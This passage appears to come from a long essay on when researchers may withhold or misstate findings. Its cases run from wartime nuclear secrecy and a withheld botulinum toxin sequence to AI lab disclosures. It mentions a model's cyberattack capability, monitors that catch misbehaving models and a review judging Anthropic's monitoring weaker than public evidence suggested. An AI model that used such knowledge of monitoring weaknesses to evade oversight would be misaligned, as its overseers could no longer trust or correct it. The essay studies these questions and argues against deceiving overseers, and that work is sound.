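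In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and got a much higher figure. The table gives the results in millibarns, which measure how likely a nucleus is to absorb a passing neutron.

| | Absorption by carbon |
|---|---|
| Fermi and Anderson, April 1940 (withheld) | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5, give or take 1 |
| Highest value at which a reactor could work, by a German calculation | 7.8 |
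| Modern estimate | 3.15 |

Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and Germany relied on heavy water but never got enough of it. Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the usual story of Bothe's mistake. Bothe's and Fermi's teams relied on the same inaccurate figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, and Fermi's result was probably close to the truth only because of errors in his experiment. When American physicists repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. Bothe's graphite also contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist detected the boron within months. An army review in February 1942 took it into account but judged that German industry could not make purer graphite in practice.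 The coke needed was scarce, and steelmakers wanted it too. The Americans succeeded that year largely because they had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania.

If Park and colleagues are right, Fermi's figure would have given German physicists an earlier reason to suspect their graphite, but they would still have needed better graphite. The secret probably mattered less than Szilard's admirers have supposed. Szilard could not have known that in 1940, and withholding one number did little harm.

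### Leaving an enemy's mistake alone

Fermi's group did not deceive Bothe. It withheld the figure nine months before he made his measurement, so nobody at Columbia could have been counting on his error. The group wanted German physicists to stay ignorant, and the Germans then reached a wrong answer on their own.

Suppose a spy had told Fermi about Bothe's result in 1941, and Fermi had kept quiet. Chisholm and Feehan would count his silence as deception by omission, but Carson's and Mahon's narrower definitions would not. Fermi would no doubt have welcomed the mistake, but Bothe did not expect an American to check his work and was not relying on Fermi's silence. Leaving an adversary's error uncorrected is withholding, as long as one does nothing to support the error. If Fermi had published a false figure of 7.5 to reassure Bothe, he would have been deceiving Bothe and every other physicist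 who read the paper.

The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. He noticed that recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany never mentioned fission, and he correctly inferred that scientists there were working on it in secret. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) describes the letter he wrote to Stalin in April 1942, urging him to act. Stalin ordered a small project that September, but it is uncertain how much the letter mattered, because Soviet spies were also reporting on the British project.

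Breit's committee might have made the missing papers less noticeable to Flerov by letting more harmless ones through. That would have been honest if the harmless papers were worth publishing anyway. But if the committee had picked them to make foreign readers think nothing was missing, it would have been misleading those readers, even though the papers were true.

### A toxin without its sequence

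In 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was the first new type of botulinum toxin in 40 years, found in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known, and the antitoxins they tried did not neutralize this one. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the researchers withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could make the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed.

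The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors must deposit such sequences in a public database, and published an editorial explaining why, so readers knew what was missing. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, praised the decision and knew of no earlier case in which a life sciences journal had removed data for security reasons. But they asked how responsible scientists would get the sequence to confirm the work, who would count as responsible, and whether the secrecy would ever end.

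Nobody had settled those questions, and other laboratories could not check the discovery. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom from Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher in Germany, repeatedly asked the team's leader, Stephen Arnon, for the sequence. Rummel said Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. He also said even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, complained that nobody else could tell whether the toxin was new.

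Government scientists also had trouble getting the bacterium itself, which they wanted so they could test whether stockpiled treatments worked against it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014.

The public knew that the sequence was secret but heard a false account of who had wanted it kept secret. The California department told the media that it had withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies. In April 2014 it admitted to NPR that this was untrue and said it regretted the error. People who can't see a finding have to rely on the judgment of those who have, so it matters a good deal whether several federal agencies or one scientist made the decision.

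In June 2015, scientists from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin reported that existing antitoxin did neutralize the toxin. One of them guessed that the California team had used an older, weaker product. She and her colleagues concluded that the toxin was a variant of a known type, with a hybrid structure. By then federal scientists had published the sequence, which other researchers had needed to work out again, according to CIDRAP.

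The original fear had some basis. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, which Arnon co-wrote, Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019) note that antitoxins were 16 to 1,080 times less potent against this toxin than against ordinary type A. They warn that a single vial might not be enough for some patients.

Arnon's team had good reason not to put the sequence in a public database in 2013. It is harder to defend withholding the sequence from laboratories that already handled botulinum toxins and could have tested the team's claim. If the claim was wrong, the sequence was less dangerous than the team thought, and if it was right, those laboratories needed to start work on a treatment.

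### Secrecy among colleagues at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of very capable AI, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its research private unless it specifically decided to publish it. MIRI feared that ideas meant to make AI safer could also help people build dangerous AI sooner. It also wanted its researchers to pursue ideas without constantly worrying about whether they would be safe to publish.

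Because MIRI announced the policy, outsiders knew that it had unpublished work. A former researcher later complained that the institute discouraged its staff from asking one another who was working on secret projects. The researcher argued that nobody could reconstruct an idea about AI from a list of the people working on it. MIRI could have let staff say that they were on a secret project without saying which one. Since the stricter rule did so little for security, the researcher suspected that it served to isolate staff from one another.

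A commenter suggested that many researchers preferred to say nothing because that was easier than keeping track of how much they could say. The critic replied that the rule was compulsory. The critic seems right, since anyone who found silence easier could have stayed silent under the looser rule too. A list of names might reveal something if, say, three experts in the same technique all started secret projects in one month. But that is a weak clue, and colleagues would probably notice the pattern anyway.

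In late 2020 MIRI said it was moving away from its main research program because it no longer had enough hope in it. Most of the work was unpublished, so outsiders could learn little from what had gone wrong.

### A model that finds security flaws

A developer may have to warn people about a danger while withholding most of the evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, including the major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. More than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so Anthropic gave different people different amounts of information.

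| Who | What Anthropic gave them |
|---|---|
| The public | A general account of what the model could do, details of a few flaws that developers had already fixed, and coded records of some others |
| People who maintain the affected software | Details of the flaws in their own software |
| Selected organizations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation | Access to the model, so that they could look for flaws and fix them |

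The coded records were cryptographic hashes, short strings of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but if Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. A hash stops a company from inventing or improving its findings afterward, but it can't show that a flaw is real, and readers still have to wait for the document.

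The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model and published its own results. In three of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. These results gave readers some independent evidence of what the model could do without revealing a flaw that an attacker could use. Readers still had to take Anthropic's word for the number of flaws and the severity of most of them.

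### "Too dangerous to share"

Announcing that a product is dangerously capable is also good advertising. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared that people would misuse the full one. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may still have been reasonable, since nobody knew in February how people would use the model, but outsiders had little evidence at the time to answer the critics.

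Calling results dangerous can also hide that they are weak. A laboratory whose experiment failed can say its results are too hazardous to publish, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one with a real discovery. Scientists also have ordinary reasons to withhold results. *Openness versus Secrecy in Scientific Research* (2005) counts protecting priority and credit among the good reasons for secrecy, alongside reducing threats to security. But rivals would object much sooner to "We want to publish first" than to "This could help terrorists." Paul Keim, a geneticist who had joined in praising the toxin paper's redaction, later wrote that it is unethical to impede competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial motives. There is no public evidence that Arnon had such a motive. An army scientist who described himself as a friend told NPR that he respected Arnon's conviction, but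 did not say whether the decision was right.

A company can also abuse the label to avoid embarrassment. Suppose the company whose unreleased model failed a safety test tells the journalist that it can't discuss the result because that would help attackers. That may be true of the prompts that made the model fail, but it is much less plausible for the fact that the model failed or for its score. The company may have other reasons to withhold those, such as trade secrecy, but if it knows they wouldn't help an attacker, it is lying about its reason. The journalist can ask which part of the result is dangerous and whether the company would release the rest.

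But outsiders shouldn't treat every such claim as a bluff. That would punish honest researchers for knowing something dangerous, and some of them might reveal too much to save their reputations. Others might avoid studying dangers at all.

### Letting someone else look

A researcher who can't show the public a finding can often show it to a reviewer the public trusts, who reports whether the finding is real and whether the danger justifies withholding it. The reviewer needs enough expertise to judge, should not be a competitor or depend on the researcher for work, and must be free to disagree in public. Otherwise the researcher could pick a friendly reviewer or bury an unfavorable opinion.

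The reviewer doesn't have to see everything. Suppose a company has withheld 20 findings as hazardous, and 5 of them aren't hazardous. A reviewer who reads 4 at random has a 72 percent chance of seeing at least one of those 5. Sampling limits how much can leak, and the company knows that the reviewer might ask for any of its files.

Keim proposed something similar after the botulinum case. He thought the team could have shared the sequence confidentially, under the agreements laboratories already use to exchange materials. A third party with no stake in the research could manage access, and a "sunset clause" could set a date for releasing the data. One of the journal's own reviewers had already suggested publishing the sequence after a year or two, once treatments existed. One advantage of a deadline is that scientists have to request an extension if they want to keep the data secret for longer.

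Reviewers must also judge who would use the information. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, researchers can share a hazard that is easy to discover, because the attackers probably know it already and defenders may not. If there are many unskilled attackers, even an easy discovery may be worth withholding, since most of them would never make it themselves. For example, a foreign intelligence service can probably work out how to bypass a model's safeguards, but thousands of casual users may be able to do so only if someone publishes a method.

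Withholding a finding can also be dangerous. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a gene to the mousepox virus enabled it to kill vaccinated mice. Some scientists thought the paper might help someone modify smallpox in the same way. The Australian government supported publication, largely because other laboratories might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realizing the danger.

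It helps to have these arrangements in place before anyone needs them. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals leave out the key mutations. The board then learned that export controls and other rules made partial publication unworkable, as Casadevall and colleagues recount. The journals had to print all the results or none, and both papers came out in full in 2012.

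### Publishing false details

A researcher could go further and publish false details, so that an attacker who follows them will fail. Some scientists suspected the physicist Paul Chu of doing this to his competitors in 1987. His manuscripts on a new superconductor had the symbol for ytterbium (Yb) instead of yttrium (Y), and rumors about ytterbium spread before the papers came out. Chu said it was a typing error, and he corrected it before publication, so the journal's readers got the right formula. If the error had been deliberate, it would have deceived only the editors and reviewers, and anyone they leaked it to.

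A false detail in a published paper would reach many more people. If Arnon's team had printed a false sequence for the toxin, other laboratories might have designed diagnostic tests that missed real cases. If a safety researcher published a fake method for getting around a model's safeguards, engineers at other companies could spend weeks defending against it. A skilled attacker would try the method, see that it failed, and move on, but a student who cited it in a review article might never learn that it was fake.

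An enemy who expects false information may doubt true information too. The historian David Holloway describes an example in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In October 1941 a Soviet spy sent Moscow a British report explaining that a uranium bomb was possible. Moscow did nothing with the report at first, partly because the Germans were advancing on the city and partly because Lavrenti Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, apparently thought information from this group of spies seemed too good and suspected a trap. Scientists might hope to create such doubts by planting false papers, but then their colleagues would also have to doubt the journals.

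False details are easier to justify when only an intruder will see them. Companies sometimes put a file of fake passwords on their servers and set an alarm to go off if anyone tries to use one. Employees have no reason to open the file, and the security team can tell anyone who finds it by accident that the passwords are fake. Journal papers have no similar safeguard to keep false details from misleading innocent readers.

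## Whether high stakes can justify deceiving

A fake finding in a journal misleads innocent readers, but most people would accept that if the alternative were a catastrophe. Suppose an evaluator at an AI company believes that a new model could help someone start a pandemic. Her tests haven't shown this, and her managers plan to release the model tomorrow. If she reports that the model failed a test it passed, they will delay the release while engineers look for the fault. If her lie lowered the chance of a pandemic that kills a million people by just one percentage point, it would save 10,000 lives on average. If she refuses to lie, she may seem to care more about keeping her conscience clean than about those people.

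The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a similar argument about self-defense in *Methods of Ethics*. Most people think we may kill an attacker to protect ourselves or others, and Sidgwick thought it would be strange if we were not allowed to lie to him when a lie would protect us better. But the evaluator's managers aren't attacking anyone. They may be careless, or she may be wrong about the model, so her justification for deceiving them depends on the number of lives at stake.

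### Kant and the murderer

Immanuel Kant denied that high stakes can justify lying, even when a friend's life is at risk. In 1797 Benjamin Constant criticized a "German philosopher" for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend is hiding in our house. Constant thought we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant replied in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* that the duty to be truthful has no exceptions.

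Kant assumed that the householder can't stay silent and has to answer yes or no. *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (Timmermann, 2025) explains that the murderer is threatening to kill the householder too. Augustine had discussed an easier version, which Timmermann recounts in the *Introduction* to a 2025 book on Kant's essay. The pursuers ask whether a man is in a particular place, and a refusal to answer would suggest that he is. Augustine advised saying, "I know where he is but I will never point it out." His model was a bishop who told an emperor's messengers that he would neither lie nor betray a fugitive, and who held to this under torture.

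Kant granted that the lie does not wrong the murderer, because he is forcing the householder to speak. But he thought the lie wrongs humanity in general, because it makes people's declarations less credible, and contracts depend on declarations. Timmermann calls this argument "woefully inadequate", which seems right, since nobody will doubt their own contracts because a stranger lied to a murderer.

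Kant also argued that liars must answer for whatever follows from their lies. Suppose the friend has slipped out unnoticed. If the householder honestly says that the friend is inside, the murderer will search the house, and neighbors may catch him there. If the householder lies and says that the friend has left, the murderer may go back outside and run into the friend. Kant would hold the liar responsible for that death, but he would not blame an honest householder whose answer led the murderer to the victim. That is too easy on the honest householder, who can see what will probably happen. But the example does show that a well-meant lie can go wrong because the liar is mistaken about the facts, as Sartre's prisoner was about the cemetery.

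Korsgaard (1986) argues in *The Right to Lie* that one of Kant's own tests permits lying to the murderer at the door. The test asks whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone in the same situation did it. A murderer who asks questions has to hide his plan, and he assumes the householder doesn't know he is a murderer. He would therefore believe the lie even if everyone always lied to murderers. Timmermann doubts that the murderer's dishonesty should matter, since in older versions of the story he runs in with his sword drawn, and it would be odd if we could lie only to murderers who hide their intentions.

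Unlike the householder's lie, the evaluator's lie fails the test. Her managers would delay the release because evaluators normally report what they find. If every worried evaluator invented failures, managers would stop taking reported failures seriously.

Kant also required us to treat other people as capable of choosing their own ends. Korsgaard argues that every lie violates this requirement, because a lie works only on people who don't know they are being lied to and so can't agree to it. The liar uses other people's reasoning as a tool. If the evaluator invents a failed test, her managers will think they are making a decision about safety when she has already made it for them.

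Korsgaard concludes that Kant described how people should treat one another in an ideal world, and that we need special principles for dealing with evil. Such principles might well permit lying to the murderer, but they would do much less to justify deception by the evaluator, who can tell her managers what she fears and refuse to approve the release.

### How much harm is enough

Someone who would lie to the murderer can still think that lying is usually wrong even when it does some good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* calls this threshold deontology. It holds that we must obey certain moral rules even when breaking them would have better results, but only until obeying them would do severe enough harm. On one version, we may not torture an innocent person to save two lives, but we may do it to save a thousand. On another version, the threshold depends on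 how serious the wrong is. Lying is usually far less serious than torture, so saving one life might justify a lie.

Critics ask why the threshold for torture should be 1,000 lives instead of 900. They also point out that a precise threshold has strange results. If 999 people were in danger, it might be permissible to endanger one more, because we could then save all 1,000 by killing someone innocent. These are good objections to an exact number, but they are less troubling for someone who thinks that the threshold is vague and that the case of a murderer hunting our friend is clearly past it.

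Uncertainty is a bigger problem for safety researchers. The householder has the murderer in front of him, but the evaluator is worried about something that may never happen. If we multiply the number of deaths by their probability, a one-in-a-million chance that eight billion people die counts as 8,000 deaths. Researchers who study the risk of human extinction could then pass almost any threshold for justified lying in their routine work. To keep the rule against lying in force for the whole profession, we have to ask how much difference a particular lie would make and how good the evidence for that is.

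Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century English writer, gave a reason for lying to the murderer that doesn't depend on counting lives. He said we already have an obligation not to betray a man to his killer. Even if the evaluator has a similar obligation to protect the public, she can't meet it by making up results, because she protects the public by reporting what her tests find.

Bok also made an exception for emergencies. *The Truth, the Partial Truth, Something Like the Truth* quotes a passage from *Lying* in which she put first the cases where innocent people may die and "only a lie can deflect the danger". Even then, she thought the lie was unwarranted if the liar knew a truthful statement would have worked, so the evaluator still has to look for an honest way to stop the release.

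### Sidgwick on lies and secrecy

Sidgwick, a utilitarian, judged conduct by its effect on everyone's happiness. He thought lies do harm by misleading particular people and by weakening people's confidence in one another's statements. In his view, a lie that does neither kind of harm could be right. His example is a voter who lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. Misleading the questioner is useful, and if people stop believing what voters say about their votes, the ballot becomes more secret.

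Sidgwick extended this to other legitimate secrets. If everyone expected to hear lies when they asked questions they had no right to ask, secrets would be well protected. He admitted that such lies might eventually stop deceiving anyone, but he saw no harm in that, because the secrets would still be safe.

This is a reasonable defense of the voter, whose boss might punish her for refusing to answer, and who loses very little if nobody believes what she says about her vote. It works badly for AI companies because people need to be able to believe some of what the companies say about safety. If everyone expected companies to lie about failed tests, a company whose model had passed could not reassure anyone.

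Sidgwick's voter follows a rule he could recommend to everyone. Sidgwick also considered acts that would do good only if few people imitated them. An army marching across a bridge might break it, but one traveler won't. Similarly, one person's lie might do more good than harm even if widespread lying would be a disaster. He concluded that it could be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly. He thought it might even be best to keep this conclusion secret, since people who heard it could use it as an excuse.

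The philosopher Bernard Williams condemned this as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. The phrase suggests an elite that governs people by principles it hides from them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, because anyone who judges acts only by their consequences does seem committed to his conclusion. Brad Hooker notes in a reply, *Publicity in morality*, that they accept strong reasons for avoiding secret morality in most circumstances. Bok's publicity test rules out secret morality altogether, since nobody can publicly defend an act that is right only if the public doesn't know about it.

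Sidgwick thought such cases were very rare, because a conscientious person could seldom be sure that her lie would not spread, and hiding it would damage her own habit of telling the truth. He also noticed that the argument fails in a community of enlightened utilitarians, where no one could claim that her lie would be an exception, because the others would be reasoning the same way.

AI safety researchers are a little like that community, because they read the same papers and worry about the same disasters. If the evaluator finds the argument for inventing a failure convincing, evaluators at other companies probably will too, so she can't count on being the only one who invents one.

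### A toy calculation

Even someone who cares only about results has to compare the lie with the alternatives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evaluator's lie does 10 units of good if nobody detects it, because it delays a dangerous release. If someone detects it, the lie does 60 units of harm, because the company releases the model anyway, dismisses her and ignores her later warnings. If she honestly refuses to approve the release, her managers may or may not listen, so this does 4 units of good on average. Doing nothing is worth 0.

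If p is the probability of detection, the lie's expected value is:

10 × (1 − p) − 60 × p = 10 − 70p

This is greater than 0 when p is below 1/7, or about 14 percent. It is greater than 4 only when p is below 6/70, or about 9 percent.

| Chance of detection | The lie | Honest refusal | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 20% | −4 | 4 | 0 |

At 10 percent, lying is better than doing nothing but worse than refusing. An evaluator who thinks she must either lie or let the release go ahead will make the mistake Bok worried about by choosing to lie when refusing would be better.

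The evaluator is also badly placed to estimate the numbers. She may think of one suspicious manager and forget the other ways people could find out. If five colleagues each have an independent 2 percent chance of noticing that the test log doesn't match her report, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 percent. That is already too high for the lie to be better than an honest refusal, and it doesn't include engineers who might repeat the test next month.

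Her estimate of the benefit depends on her being right that the model is dangerous. If there is only a 60 percent chance that it is, and delaying a safe model does no good, an undetected lie is worth 6 on average instead of 10. Lying is then better than refusing only if the chance of detection is below about 3 percent. She may also be wrong about the value of refusing if she has never tried it. If her managers would take a refusal seriously enough to make it worth 7, then even with an undetected lie worth 10, lying is better only if the chance of detection is below about 4 percent.

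An evaluator who has already decided to lie will tend to get all of these estimates wrong in ways that favor lying. She will think that the danger is certain, that nobody will find out, and that her managers would never listen to an honest warning.

The calculation so far also leaves out the harm to her colleagues. Bok told Moyers that when the news exposes someone who has done a lot of deceiving, "it casts aspersion on all the others." Managers may then want proof of every failure that an honest evaluator at the same company reports. If we count this as another 30 units lost when the lie is detected, lying beats refusing only if the chance of detection is below 6 percent. Other people may suffer too, as Pakistani children did after the CIA's vaccination ruse.

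The wrong to the managers is different because it doesn't depend on detection. The evaluator has manipulated their decision even if they never find out. Someone who gives weight to that wrong could subtract a fixed amount from the lie's value. If the amount is 6 or more, lying can't be better than refusing, even when detection is impossible.

High stakes change this sum less than we might expect. If we multiply the gain, the loss and the value of refusing by 1,000, the lie is still worth telling only if its chance of detection is below 9 percent. The 6 units for the wrong to the managers now hardly matter, which is what threshold deontologists mean when they say that enough harm can outweigh a wrong. But the evaluator is no more likely to get away with the lie than before, and if the danger is 1,000 times greater, being disbelieved the next time she gives a warning would also be far worse.

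High stakes strengthen the case for lying when the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss and there is no good alternative. That describes the murderer case fairly well. If the murderer sees through the lie, the friend is in roughly the same danger as if the householder had told the truth, and the householder can't safely refuse to answer. Our intuition that the householder should lie may be right, but we can infer little from it about an evaluator who can refuse to answer and has a reputation to lose.

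Bok also told Moyers that in a crisis people are tempted to let go of their principles "just for now". A householder's crisis ends when the murderer leaves, but people who worry about AI may feel that they are in a crisis for their whole careers, because a more capable model is always on the way.

### Hiding how worried one is

Many more safety researchers have to decide how much to say about their own fears than will ever consider faking a test. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone may worry that officials will call her an extremist, or that her company will stop inviting her to meetings. She could keep her access by sounding calmer than she is.

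Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur, and a coauthor who signs as Gabe attacked this strategy in a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two had talked to people who privately thought that progress toward artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as humans across most tasks, should stop. They considered a halt politically impossible, so they argued for weaker measures and avoided outright lies but kept quiet about what they wanted. The post's main example was support for "responsible scaling policies", under which companies keep building more capable models but promise to strengthen safeguards along the way. Leahy and Gabe wrote that hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things, is lying."

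In the most popular reply, a commenter named Daniel objected that most people wouldn't call hiding a belief a lie, though it may be misleading or even dishonest. He also defended campaigning for a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and she isn't being dishonest unless she misrepresents her preference.

Daniel is right about the word, since the people in question avoid saying anything they believe is false. "Predictably" is also too broad a test for deception, because a speaker can predict a misunderstanding without intending it. But as another commenter pointed out, correcting the word doesn't answer the complaint. If officials misunderstand what researchers believe, it is still worth asking who is responsible.

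Suppose a researcher thinks that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and that companies should stop building more capable models. She meets an official to discuss a rule about reporting security breaches. If the official only wants advice on the rule, she can leave out her opinion about stopping. The official has no reason to expect it, so leaving it out is ordinary reticence, and supporting the rule doesn't imply that she thinks it is enough. But if the official had asked her to explain the most serious risks from AI, the official would expect to hear about the one that worries her most, and a briefing that omitted it would be a half-truth.

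Choosing moderate words is harder to judge because it can mean two things. The researcher can tactfully say "I think there's about a one-in-ten chance that this kills everyone", speaking quietly and without calling anyone reckless, and the official still learns what she thinks. She can also say "There are some risks we'll need to manage", which is true, but the official will assume she would have used stronger words if she believed something so extreme. If she chose the phrase so that the official would underestimate her fears, she is using a true statement to mislead. Reporting that a model failed two tests when it failed five misleads people in the same way.

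If the official asks, "Do you think companies should stop?" and she answers "No", she is lying, even if she has good reasons for wanting influence and plans to use it well. She could honestly argue for a second-best policy by saying, "Yes, but I don't expect that to happen, and this rule would help in the meantime." She could also say that she doesn't discuss her personal views. As with test results, refusing to answer keeps her view private only if she would also refuse when her answer was reassuring.

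The people Leahy and Gabe describe may not know whether they are being reticent or deceiving. One way to tell is to ask what the plan requires the official to believe. A researcher who just wants to spend a short meeting on the security rule doesn't need the official to believe anything about how worried she is. But if she keeps her seat on a committee only because the official thinks she isn't very worried, her plan depends on a false belief. If she chooses her words to maintain that belief, she is deceiving the official, even if every sentence is true.

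A researcher can also have a good reason to withhold her opinion. Suppose she has said for years that the risk is about 1 percent, and a classified test convinces her that it is 10 percent. If she announces the new figure the next week, people may guess what the test found. She can decline to give a figure, but she shouldn't repeat the old one.

Leahy and Gabe's best evidence of harm concerns researchers as a group. They say people repeatedly told them that they were a minority and that most of the AI safety community didn't want progress to stop. People could wrongly believe this without anyone having lied. Suppose 50 researchers speak publicly about AI policy, and 35 of them privately want a halt. Only 10 say so, while the other 25 talk about the policies they think are achievable. An official who listens to all 50 might conclude that 20 percent want a halt, when the true figure is 70 percent.

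Each of the 25 may have been merely reticent, and none of them could have corrected the official's impression alone. But their silence makes speaking riskier for everyone else, because the 10 who speak look like extremists. Leahy and Gabe therefore argue that researchers should speak up together. They admit people will lose influence in the short term by being honest, but predict that honesty will bring more allies later. They offer little evidence for that prediction, though the researchers who expect to do more good by staying quiet may not have much either.

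The toy calculation suggests that hiding one's fears is riskier than it looks. Leahy and Gabe could write their post only because many people had told them in private what they wouldn't say in public. A researcher who confides in friends and colleagues for years gives many people the chance to expose her. If one of them does, officials who have heard similar calm assurances from her colleagues will have reason to wonder which colleagues were sincere.

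## Ways to keep a secret without misleading

People usually learn one another's secrets in stages, such as when a new employee reads the internal test reports, an official gets a security clearance, or a colleague becomes a friend. In *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*, Chana Messinger and Andrew Critch (2022) propose judging people and organizations by what happens at those moments.

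### The onion test

Messinger and Critch compare a person or an institution to an onion. Each layer may hide what is in the next, but it must not mislead people about the kind of thing they would find there. Someone who gets further in can expect to learn new facts, but she shouldn't be shocked by the kind of facts they are.

In one positive example, a man says "I usually treat my health information as private," and people who get to know him better learn that he has gout and diabetes. In a negative example, he says much the same thing and they learn that he deals in cocaine. A commenter thought this a poor example because everyone expects drug dealers to hide their crimes, and suggested someone who hides a sexually transmitted disease from his partners. That example is better because partners expect to be told about such a disease and will take silence to mean that he doesn't have one.

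A researcher who always says "I don't discuss unreleased models" passes the test. A journalist who later joined the company and found the failed evaluation would learn something new, but the refusal would have led her to expect that kind of thing. Epoch AI failed the test with its mathematicians, who kept their problems out of email for security and then learned that OpenAI had them.

A signpost can still leave people with the wrong idea. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong imagined a friend who says he keeps his finances private. The reviewer might guess that the friend is broke, pay for his dinner several times, and be annoyed to learn that he is rich. The friend hasn't misled anyone by keeping his finances private, but if he notices the mistake and keeps accepting dinners because of it, he is relying on a false belief, like the press officer who expected journalists to misread the company's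 silence.

Messinger also worries that paying too much attention to integrity can reveal that a secret exists, at least when the speaker isn't very skilled. If an evaluator who has never mentioned biological weapons suddenly announces that she keeps results about them private, people will learn that she probably has some. She needs to announce this policy before she has any results to protect. As the LessWrong reviewer pointed out, she also has to imagine what she would say if she had nothing to hide.

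Another commenter asked how the test applies to hazardous information. One reply suggested saying something like "by default, I won't tell you things I think will make you worse off." A critic found this patronizing and said it gives the listener no idea what to expect. Both complaints seem fair. A researcher could instead say "I don't share ways around a model's safeguards," which is narrower and doesn't require judging what is good for the listener.

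The onion test also can't show whether a secret is justified. A company could announce that it never tells anyone about safety failures. Nobody who later discovered a failure would be shocked, but the people in danger would still have had no warning.

### A refusal fixed in advance

A researcher who gives the same refusal whether the results are good or bad reveals nothing about the test, but can never share good news.

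Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Meta-Honesty* argues that nobody can be completely consistent about refusing to answer questions. A speaker would have to refuse even when she had nothing to hide, if she would have had something to hide in another situation, and there are too many such situations. A researcher who wanted to protect every possible secret about her work couldn't say whom she was meeting for lunch, because one day she might be meeting a regulator.

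She therefore has to limit the refusal to a topic, and it should be one that outsiders can recognize without knowing the secret. She could decline to discuss unreleased models, for example, but declining to discuss "anything sensitive" wouldn't work, because each refusal would reveal that she considers the subject sensitive. Writing the rule down before any results arrive also helps. Her colleagues can then give the same answer, and the journalist can see that nobody invented the rule to cover up a particular failure.

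The refusal fails when the journalist asks about a related topic that the researcher normally discusses. If she has always said whether a release is on schedule, and one month she declines to, the journalist can guess that it is delayed. The refusal also fails with people who won't accept it. Yudkowsky's example is the Nazis at the door, who would search the house of anyone who would neither confirm nor deny that she was hiding someone.

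### Naming what is missing

Refusing to discuss a whole topic hides more than most researchers need to hide. In a written report, a researcher can publish most of the material and say what kind of thing she removed, as California requires of developers who redact their safety documents. For example, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains in general terms that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

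When a company says it has left something out and gives a reason, readers know they don't have the whole picture and can ask whether the reason fits the gap. Rivals and attackers also learn there is something to look for. A mark at each gap is more useful than a notice at the front because readers can see whether the company removed one number or most of an argument.

This method is weakest when the category is very broad. Almost anything about how a company trains and tests its models could be called "commercially sensitive", so that label barely narrows down what is missing. Even with a precise label, such as "details of our monitoring", readers can't tell whether the missing details would reassure or alarm them.

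### Saying which way the missing evidence points

Suppose a company publishes ten examples of its monitoring system catching a misbehaving model, but withholds five others. Readers who know that five are missing will probably assume they resemble the ten. The company could correct that assumption, without describing any of the five, by writing, "The examples we left out are less reassuring."

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gave readers this kind of correction in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples withheld from the public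 version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Readers of the public report now know to trust the monitoring less, but not how much less. The correction is credible partly because Anthropic would rather not have made it. If Anthropic had written that its unpublished evidence supported its conclusions, readers would have learned little, since any company would want them to believe that. The method has a drawback here too, because attackers also learn that the monitoring is weaker than it looks.

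A summary of secret evidence can mislead even when it is true. The public version of the August report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

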